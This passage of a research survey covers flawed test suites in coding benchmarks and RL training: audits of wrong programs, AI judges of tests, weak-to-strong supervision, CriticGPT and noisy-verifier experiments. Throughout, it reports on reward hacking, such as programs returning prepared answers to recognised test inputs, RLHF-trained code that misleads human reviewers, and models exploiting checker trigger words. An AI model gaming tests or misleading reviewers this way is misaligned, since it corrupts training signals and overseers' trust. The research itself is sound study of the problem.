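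The judges were again AI models. On SWE-smith, the share judged wrong was 6.4% if two reviewers had to agree and 10.5% if either was enough. A later pass over the rest of that set brought the total to 324 wrong programs among 5,016. The checks used few inputs per program and can miss errors, so Rajan treats such counts as lower bounds.

A few of the wrong programs recognised the test's inputs and returned prepared answers, but many were ordinary bad fixes. In one, a login component stopped enforcing two of its security checks. Two of the nine wrong programs in Open-SWE-Traces passed because the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a program that ignored the issue entirely would have earned the full reward.

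The reference solution can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues compared HumanEval's reference solutions with solutions they wrote themselves and found defects in 18 of the references, or 11% of the tasks. One that was supposed to check dates rejected 31 December 1999, and none of the original tests revealed this. In the SWE-smith audit, 15 programs that differed harmlessly from the reference followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

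A faulty reference makes correct programs look wrong and hides any wrong program that shares its fault. TestJack, for example, discards every test that the reference fails.

### Writing tests that close the gaps

Once an audit confirms that a program is wrong, the obvious repair is to add a test that rejects it. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write such tests for some of the tasks it had hacked. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. In the failures that Rajan examined, the tests contained mistakes such as a wrong import or an assertion that stated the opposite of the documented behaviour.

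Rajan also had an AI judge read the tests and decide whether each would block the wrong patch. Running the tests confirmed or refuted 61 of the judge's "yes" answers, and 30 of those were wrong. In the clearest comparison, the judge considered seven tasks repaired, but only one was.

Both kinds of mistake are easy to catch by running the new test on the reference and on the wrong program. Using these checks, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong programs in SWE-smith. But a test that accepts the reference and rejects the wrong program may still reject another correct program.

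In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had 12 AI agent set-ups write test suites for 619 tasks, and ran each suite on an average of 45 right and 89 wrong patches per task. Their strictest measure required a suite to fail on the original code, pass on the reference, accept every right patch and reject every wrong one. GPT-5.6-sol did best by this measure, but its suites met it on only 9.21% of tasks.

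GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected 88.57% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's suites were more balanced, rejecting 74% of wrong patches and accepting 76% of right ones, but they met the strictest measure on only 5.5% of tasks. A suite fails that measure if it misjudges even one of more than a hundred patches. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks that test writers found easy.

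Another problem is that the labels "right" and "wrong" come from the benchmarks' official tests. In one task, about a web server's default addresses, an AI-written test didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check. It also required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require. The issue mentions neither the order nor the error. The AI-written suites may be somewhat better than their scores indicate, because a suite loses credit if it rejects a bad patch that the official tests accept. But many patches would have to be mislabelled to explain why the best suites reject half of those labelled right.

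### What people had missed in the suites they approved

All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had passed a review by three developers, yet SWE-ABS rejected patches that the original tests had accepted on half of the tasks. However, OpenAI had mainly asked the developers whether the tests would reject correct solutions.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a fairer test of human review, because its engineers did consider whether the tests missed part of the requested change. After their repairs, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to get wrong patches past the tests on 100 of the remaining tasks, once with access to the tests and once without. It succeeded on 23 tasks, and for each one Rajan produced a further test that the reference solution passed and the patch failed. On another 35 tasks, patches passed the tests but the checks could not establish whether they were wrong, so the model's success rate was between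 23% and 58%.

Other suites resisted similar attacks better. The model hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results such as fitted parameters, an AI agent with up to an hour per task failed to get past any of the 61 graders it attacked. But resistance to attack doesn't guarantee that a grader will reject an honest mistake. When Rajan deliberately corrupted the reference results, 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong ones, including one table with missing values in place of the answers.

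One experiment in TestJack resembles a reviewer's job. Before seeing any submitted program, an AI agent compared the task description with the tests and the reference solution, looked for unchecked requirements, and wrote tests for them. On three benchmarks, these tests caught 13.4% of the programs that the full audit refuted. The system then examined up to three passing programs per task, wrote tests for them, and ran those tests on all the others, which raised the share caught to 72.4%. The full audit had not refuted about half of the programs that the extra tests rejected, so those tests may have been too strict.

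The agent's main problem was a lack of information about which mistakes to look for, rather than poor reading. Many errors depend on how a particular program does the job, and nothing in the description or the tests hints at them. Human reviewers might also do much better if they saw a few passing programs alongside each suite, but none of these audits tried this.

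## Weak reviewers and AI assistance

Most of the reviewers discussed so far could probably have written the programs they were checking, given enough time. As coding models improve, more of their work will be too difficult for the people who check it to do themselves. A weak supervisor is a reviewer, human or AI, who is less capable at a task than the system whose work they review. A developer with only weak supervisors can train a model on their verdicts and hope it outperforms them, give the supervisors an AI assistant, or have an AI judge the test suites instead.

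### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A model trained on a weak supervisor's verdicts might simply copy the mistakes. It might also do better than the supervisor, because it already knows a lot about the task and only needs to learn what people want from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with small models in the role of the human reviewer:

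1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, for comparison.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

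If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% with weak labels and 80% with correct ones, the large model with weak labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, but the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the supervisor and the model it supervised were close in size. On the third task, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%. This task is the most like reviewing, because the model has to judge other models' work.

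Burns and colleagues improved some of these results, but no method worked on every task. On the language tasks, they rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The large models did copy some mistakes. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty fitting other models' errors, and their further experiments indicate that students generalise better when the errors are hard to imitate.

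People who review tests make some errors that a model could easily imitate. In the 2024 review of SWE-bench, all three reviewers often cleared tests that required an error message that wasn't in the issue. A model trained on their verdicts could learn to accept such tests. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may have learned so much about human behaviour that they imitate people's errors more readily than the models in their experiments imitated each other's.

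*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds for classification tasks. They imply that for weak-to-strong training to succeed, the weak model must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. They also imply that too much training on its labels does harm. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to discard bad labels. A second model predicts from the weak model's internal activations whether each label is correct, and the strong model trains only on those that are probably correct. On questions of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this worked as well as training on correct labels, and sometimes better.

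Developers can't read a human reviewer's internal activations, and the reviewer's stated confidence may be a poor substitute. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

### Programs that pass the reviewer's own tests

Unlike the training Burns and colleagues used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly or, more often, that a second model predicts they will rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this makes wrong answers harder to spot.

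One of the two tasks Wen and colleagues used was solving programming problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. They didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they first watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest of the problem's tests, which were in effect the kind of test suite a hurried reviewer would write. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

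Ten students with experience in Python then judged programs that the model had written before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In the other task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text. The table shows how often people were wrong overall and how often they approved a wrong answer or program.

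| Task | All verdicts that were wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

People's approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs the model wrote after training, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. Reduced effort doesn't explain the increase, because people spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test a person wrote, but later ones could pass all three to five. In one pair of wrong programs, the later one passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier one 58%, yet only the earlier one failed a test the evaluator wrote.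 The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so people relied more on running tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model on all the tests for each problem. Its programs became more correct, and the share of wrong programs that people approved rose much less. This suggests the two-test reward caused most of the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

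In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the earlier paper's evidence. They found that the code for the question-answering task cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models never saw the texts. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When they gave the full text to both the language model and the reward model, and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

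The programming result is less clearly affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training run or any of the experiments with people. If the model trained on all the tests had the same limits, as seems likely, those limits cannot fully explain why people approved so many more wrong programs from the model trained on two tests. The effect sizes are still doubtful, and with ten evaluators, the increase in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

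If the result holds, a developer who spot-checks programs during training needs a different kind of test from those used in the reward. For example, trying a few more short, simple lists on a duplicate remover is likely to repeat what the suite already checks.

### A critic for human reviewers

OpenAI tried to make reviewers stronger by training CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

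In one example, a function is supposed to open only files inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the path starts with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would get past the check. The code would accept "/safedir2/file", for instance. A test that only tries a path in an unrelated directory would miss this bug, so the comment also points to a missing test.

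Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of 50 minutes per answer, and could run the code and look things up. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the Python libraries involved.

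CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than unaided reviewers, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone, but their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments or left them unchanged, and less often added new ones. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, people who started from a generated test suite also stayed close to what the software gave them.

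McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, they asked a person to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Part of the difference may be because the critique influenced the person reading it.

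These were mostly short, single-file pieces of code, and the inserted bugs differed from the mistakes models usually make. McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether a model trained on the assisted reviews would write better code. They warn that critics may introduce consistent errors into the ratings, which could make training worse.

### AI judges of test suites

Researchers, including Oliva and colleagues in 2025, have also asked AI judges directly whether a task's tests are adequate. A newer judge, described in *The Verification Horizon*, can read the repository, run commands and inspect the tests before deciding whether the instruction is clear enough and whether the tests match it. The Qwen Team compared the judge's answers with human labels.

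They report precision, recall and F1. If a positive verdict means that the tests match, precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of matching suites that the judge identifies. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. The table shows the results for Qwen-Max, with a majority vote over three runs.

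| Information given to the judge | Clear instruction, F1 | Tests match, precision | Tests match, recall | Tests match, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 93.8% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Task and worked examples | 92.3% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Task, examples and reference solution | 90.8% | 75.9% | 87.2% | 81.2% |

Across all versions they tried, F1 was about 91–95% for clarity and 75–81% for the tests. The recall figures for the tests all fit a benchmark with 47 positive tasks, so the best version found only five more of them than the version in the first row. If "positive" means that the tests match the instructions, 13 of the 54 suites the best version approved did not match.

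F1 also depends heavily on how common the positive cases are and on which answer counts as positive. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* shows this well, because its positive cases are the bad tasks. The paper introduces ExLabel, a judge that learns from tasks people have already labelled:

1. The judge labels a task and compares its answer with the human one.
2. It writes a short lesson about what it got right or wrong, such as not to accept tests that enforce details missing from the request.
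3. It adds the lesson to a collection, or revises or deletes older lessons.
4. For each new task, it retrieves the three most relevant lessons before deciding.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model, ExLabel found 11 of 18 unclear issue texts in Python projects and wrongly flagged 7 of 282 clear ones, for an F1 of 61%. If clear texts counted as positive instead, its F1 would rise to 97.5%, but a judge that called every text clear would get 97%. An F1 of 91–95% for clarity may therefore be less impressive than it looks.

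The next table compares different ways of using GPT-5.6 Luna to judge test suites. The counts are calculated from the published rates. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that can explore the repository, and SPICE is the AI reviewer that Oliva and colleagues built. The last row is a baseline that involves no judgement.

| Judge | Inadequate suites found, of 56 | Adequate suites flagged, of 109 | F1, Python | F1, seven other languages |
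|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4 | 3 | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Claude Code | 11 | 5 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| Codex | 17 | 5 | 43.6% | 38.9% |
| SPICE | 50 | 26 | 75.8% | 35.7% |
| ExLabel | 52 | 23 | 79.4% | 40.0% |
| Flag every suite | 56 | 109 | 50.7% | 30.2% |

On Python projects, ExLabel did far better than a plain prompt, and judging a suite cost less than one cent. In the other languages, it found 37 of 62 inadequate suites and wrongly flagged 86 of 286 adequate ones, so only 30% of the suites it flagged were inadequate according to the human labels.

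Exploring the repository helped the coding agents less than one might expect. In one task, the request was to deprecate Django's length_is template filter, and the tests required a warning with exact wording. Both agents found other tests in the project that checked the wording of warnings, and concluded that the wording was part of the intended behaviour. But a solution with a differently worded warning would still do everything requested.

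Other results for issue texts are weaker. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with OpenAI's annotators on all 1,699 reviewed SWE-bench tasks and reported F1 scores from 0.10 to 0.50. The published accuracy figures are consistent with these scores only if the unclear texts are the positive cases. The version chosen for the paper's pipeline flagged only 10% of the texts the annotators considered unclear, though 83% of the texts it flagged were in that group. This comparison is harder than ExLabel's because it counts a text as unclear if even one of the three annotators objected.

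### Training on the tasks that judges keep

An inaccurate judge may still be useful if models learn more from the tasks it keeps. The Qwen Team used their judge to filter tasks for reinforcement learning. The model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro than the one trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found many more poor tasks among those that a model never solved than among those it usually solved. Removing such tasks saves computing power, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

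The ExLabel experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate successful attempts. The researchers took 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench, an automatically collected set, and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt them. Each judge discarded the tasks it considered unclear or badly tested. The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the successful attempts at the remaining tasks.

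| Filter | Successful attempts used | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| Plain prompt | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| Claude Code | 1,330 | 55.6% |
| Codex | 1,361 | 57.4% |
| SPICE | 582 | 57.6% |
| Prompt with three similar labelled tasks | 1,390 | 57.8% |
| ExLabel | 1,087 | 66.2% |

ExLabel's filter raised the score by 11.8 percentage points with less than half of the training data. With 500 test tasks, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain this difference, though it could explain most of the others. This calculation ignores variation between training runs.

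The table gives less support to the idea that a more accurate judge produces a better model. SPICE was nearly as accurate as ExLabel on Python tests, yet its filter helped no more than the prompt with three similar tasks, whose F1 on those tests was only 21%. But SPICE discarded over four fifths of the tasks, which may have included some useful ones. ExLabel may also have had an advantage in the final evaluation. It learned from the annotators whose verdicts OpenAI used to select SWE-bench Verified, so it may be more likely to keep training tasks that resemble those in that benchmark.

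None of these filters was compared with a random selection of the same size, which would separate the effect of choosing good tasks from the effect of having fewer. The Qwen Team made this comparison in a related experiment, in which a model wrote whole codebases from specifications and an AI evaluator scored them. Training on about 9,100 high-scoring attempts raised another model's result from 11.4 to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random attempts. Training for longer on all 19,050 attempts gave 24.8, so selecting by score helped, but less than using all the data.

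### Whether AI help closes the gap

The case for AI judges is that they are cheap, don't get tired, and can already match people's verdicts on Python tests fairly well. Even a small research group could use them to review every suite in a training set. They will probably also improve as the models they check improve.

But the scores measure agreement with people, who also make mistakes. If the human labels are wrong for one suite in ten, a judge that is always right would agree with only 90% of the labels, and one that has learned the annotators' habits could score higher. ExLabel is trained on such labels and tested on labels from the same annotators, so its score can't reveal the errors it shares with them. The labels also leave out every task on which the annotators disagreed, so the score doesn't measure how the judge would do on those.

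More importantly, the SWE-bench annotators mainly looked for false rejections, so a judge that agrees with them perfectly could still miss false acceptances. AI judges may be worse at noticing false acceptances. The AI agents in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro reported weak tests much less often than the engineers did, and Rajan's AI judge often approved new tests that failed to block a wrong patch.

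A judge may also share the blind spots of the model that writes the programs. If both take "keep the order" to mean ascending order, the model will write the sorting program and the judge will approve the tests that accept it. Suppose that 100 suites in a training set each accept some wrong program, and the judge catches 80 of them, whose tasks are then removed. Suppose also that the model would write the accepted wrong program on 30 of the 100 tasks. About six of those 30 tasks stay in the training set if the judge's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, but up to 20 stay if the two tend to go wrong on the same tasks, even though the judge's accuracy is the same. In the Qwen Team's experiment with whole codebases, the same model wrote the programs and scored them, so it may well have missed the errors it found hardest to avoid when writing.

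Using a different model as the judge should help, unless both models learned the same misunderstanding from similar training data. Another option is to ask the judge for an incorrect program that passes the suite and an input that makes it give the wrong output, much as GPT-5 did in *SWE-ABS*. Running the suite on the program would show whether it really passes, and a person would only have to decide whether the output for that one input is wrong. A judge that shares the model's misunderstanding would still not produce a program that reveals it.

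## What models learn from imperfect test suites

Neither people nor AI judges catch every bad test suite, so developers will train models on some of them. The harm depends on the kind of errors the suites make. The evidence comes from a simple theory, experiments that add artificial errors to a correct checker, and a few training runs with flaws found in real suites.

### How errors weaken the reward

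Suppose that a suite's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the program is right. As in the earlier calculations with Bayes' rule, let a be the share of right programs that pass and b the share of wrong programs that pass. The suite's Youden index is then

J = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate) = a − b

J is 1 for a perfect suite, 0 for a coin toss, and negative if wrong programs pass more often than right ones.

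If a share p of the model's attempts are right, the mean reward is p·a + (1 − p)·b. Subtracting it from the average reward of each kind of program gives

- a − [p·a + (1 − p)·b] = (1 − p)·J for right programs;
- b − [p·a + (1 − p)·b] = −p·J for wrong programs.

If a model's programs are right with probability p, a perfect suite gives right programs a reward 1 − p above the mean and wrong ones a reward p below it. Errors in the suite multiply both average differences by J, the share of right programs it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. For example, if a suite accepts 95% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right 30% of the time, J is 0.85 and the mean reward is 0.355. Right programs then average 0.595 above the mean and wrong ones 0.255 below it, compared with 0.7 and 0.3 under a perfect suite. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards,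 which the errors change too. In a large group, the average gap between right and wrong programs therefore shrinks from 2.18 to 1.78, a fall of 19%, compared with 15% without that division.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. In their theory, a model has a few recurring approaches to each task, and training changes how likely it is to use each one. In the simplest case there is one right approach and one wrong one. If w is the probability of the wrong one, then

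dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction of learning. If J is above zero, the wrong approach dies out. At zero nothing changes systematically, and below zero the wrong approach takes over. A smaller positive J only slows learning down. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

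They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps while flipping verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table shows its average result after training, over five runs.

| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
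| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at about zero, as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the models with noisy rewards would eventually catch up with the others.

At the same J, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The division by σ may explain this. When most attempts are wrong, a suite that accepts many of them produces more varied rewards, and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks each right program's advantage. If the model had a 12.8% chance of solving each problem and wrote eight programs at a time, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong programs would be 0.60 with only the false acceptances and 0.75 with only the false rejections. The order would reverse late in training, once most attempts were right.

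The formula fails when a suite's errors depend on how a program is wrong, as they usually do. Of the eight duplicate removers in the first example, four were right, two sorted the values and two crashed. The three original tests accept the right programs and the sorting ones, so J is 0.5, and the theory predicts that all the wrong programs will disappear. Only the crashing ones will, because the sorting programs get the same reward as the right ones. Once the crashing programs are gone, b is 1, J is 0, and the reward doesn't favour the right programs over the sorting ones. In Rad and colleagues' theory, approaches that earn the same reward also compete, and the most common one becomes more common. If the model produced more sorting programs than right ones at the start, training would increase their share.

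Even random errors can do more damage than you would expect from J. Gupta and Joshi describe mathematics experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B lost fewer than four points when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate.

### Errors that change on every attempt

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided afresh whether to invert every test result for a whole group of programs.

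With no groups inverted, Qwen3 8B reached an average score of 0.890 late in training, up from 0.487 for the untrained model. Its score was less than one percentage point lower with 20% of groups inverted, about two points lower with 30%, and much lower with 40%. These estimates are uncertain, and the loss at 20% could be almost three points. Inverting a group reverses all its advantages, so at 20% the inverted groups cancel some of the useful ones and leave 60% of the signal on average.

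Errors at the same rate did more harm when they disturbed comparisons within a group. The best score without errors was 0.900. At a 10% error rate, it was 0.891 when the errors inverted whole groups, 0.864 when they inverted all the results of individual programs, and 0.854 when they inverted single test results. The last two scores come from only two runs each. J was 0.8 in all three cases.

A real suite's mistakes don't average out like this, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled errors don't represent this kind of persistent mistake. They also tried replacing the tests with an AI judge that predicted the test results. With a small judge, the model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. These were single runs, but they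 suggest that a model can learn to exploit a checker's consistent weaknesses.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on a property of the question or the answer, such as a particular word. A model can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the error rate can change during training.

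They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then changed the checker in several ways:

- It rejected right answers written in a common format. This only delayed learning, because the models stopped using the format.
- It accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accuracy rose but stopped short of the usual level. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed and the models had little left to learn from.
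- It accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off early if the word was "Certainly" and fell almost to zero if it was "python".

Gupta and Joshi report final figures of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The models produced "Certainly" by opening with a polite phrase and then did the sum as usual, but they produced "python" by writing something that looked like code, followed by an invented result.

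Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a correct checker would have given to all the answers containing the trigger. If the trigger is common and this average is negative, training tends to collapse, because the model gives up a better method for a worse one. If the average is positive, accuracy tends to level off. A rare trigger with a negative average usually disappears before it does any damage.

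The checker's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how well the models would learn. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer false acceptances at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. In another run, the checker rejected every right answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally.

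False rejections in software tests may be harder to avoid because no single habit satisfies every suite. One suite requires a particular function name, for example, while another requires a particular warning.

Using a correct checker on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the loss when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. A developer with an accurate check that is impractical to run at every step could therefore benefit from running it occasionally, provided the errors in the regular test suite would make accuracy level off rather than collapse.

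### The MBPP experiment

Zhang studied the errors that MBPP's own tests make, without adding any. All runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with the same settings. Five runs based the reward on the original tests, about three per problem. Another five used about 105 tests per problem from the EvalPlus project instead.

Zhang preregistered the main analysis of whether training on the original tests would lower a model's score by at least 1.5 percentage points on 292 problems it had not trained on. Zhang used the extra tests to score both groups.

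During training, the models with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the models with the extra tests. On the held-out problems, the models trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The original tests made training look considerably more successful than it was, but Zhang could rule out that they had lowered the models' ability by as much as 1.5 points.

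A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which problems would produce undeserved rewards. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. On the 77 problems that the check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing 18 test suites would remove about half of the undeserved rewards.

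A correct program can fail the extra tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that 1,342, or 48%, were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the problem did not allow. This analysis was exploratory, and successive versions of the classification rules lowered the figure from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. The wrong programs were concentrated on certain problems, so the 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%. The same analysis gave 45% and 63% for two other small models.

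The experiment therefore compared two imperfect suites. The mistakes in the extra tests may have hidden some of the benefit of stricter checking, and those mistakes also account for part of the 8.37 points.

Zhang found no sign that the model learned to exploit the weak tests more over time. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also examined 11 problems on which the models kept earning rewards for programs that failed the extra tests. On nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'. Training seems to have reinforced mistakes the models already made, without teaching them new ones.

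In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage reinforced programs that were probably wrong or at least doubtful.

### Why small models cannot settle the question

Neither kind of training improved the models much. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about two points on average. The interval still allows a loss of 0.7 points, about a third of that gain. A frontier model's developers would care if weak tests reduced what it learned by a third.

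The runs were also short. Zhang's published totals imply that each one produced 6,400 programs, compared with about 5.3 million answers for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A model that finds a certain way to cheat once in 100,000 attempts would probably never find it in Zhang's experiment, but would find it about 53 times in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. Each success could also make the next more likely. Zhang ran an 800-step version with two other small models and again found no growth. That version used the same 250 problems, and for one of the models, it would have missed a rise of about four points more than half the time.

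A more capable model may also find weaknesses that a small one cannot. In Rajan's attacks on SWE-bench tasks, a newer model got wrong patches past the tests more than twice as often as an older one. MBPP problems need only a few lines of code, which leaves little room for unusual ways to pass. Zhang cites evidence that the pressure towards reward hacking grows with task length, and limits the paper's claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

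### Training on repaired tasks

Two studies from late 2026 used larger models and tasks from real codebases. The first, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang), examines the training tasks in SWE-Gym.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. If either suspected that an assertion would reject a correct program, AI agents wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it still considered it reasonable. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect assertions without knowing the verdicts. For 33, both agreed that neither the issue nor the code determined what the assertion required.

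The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty. Another set left out tasks that the untrained model never solved, a common filter that takes much less work. The last row of the table is for the audited set with added tests against false acceptances.

| Training set | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Solved on SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
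|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, without those never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher. This gain comes mainly from replacing tasks whose tests reject correct programs, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had their descriptions repaired.

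The low-compute filter did not help on average, because it removed the wrong tasks. Flawed tasks that the model never solves mostly waste computing power. Those it sometimes solves do more harm, and they supplied 19.5% of the groups from which the model could learn. For example, one suite required the exact wording of a warning, which the issue did not give. In one group of eight programs, two reproduced that wording and passed, while four failed only that test. The two that passed received an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so training rewarded the model for guessing or remembering the wording.

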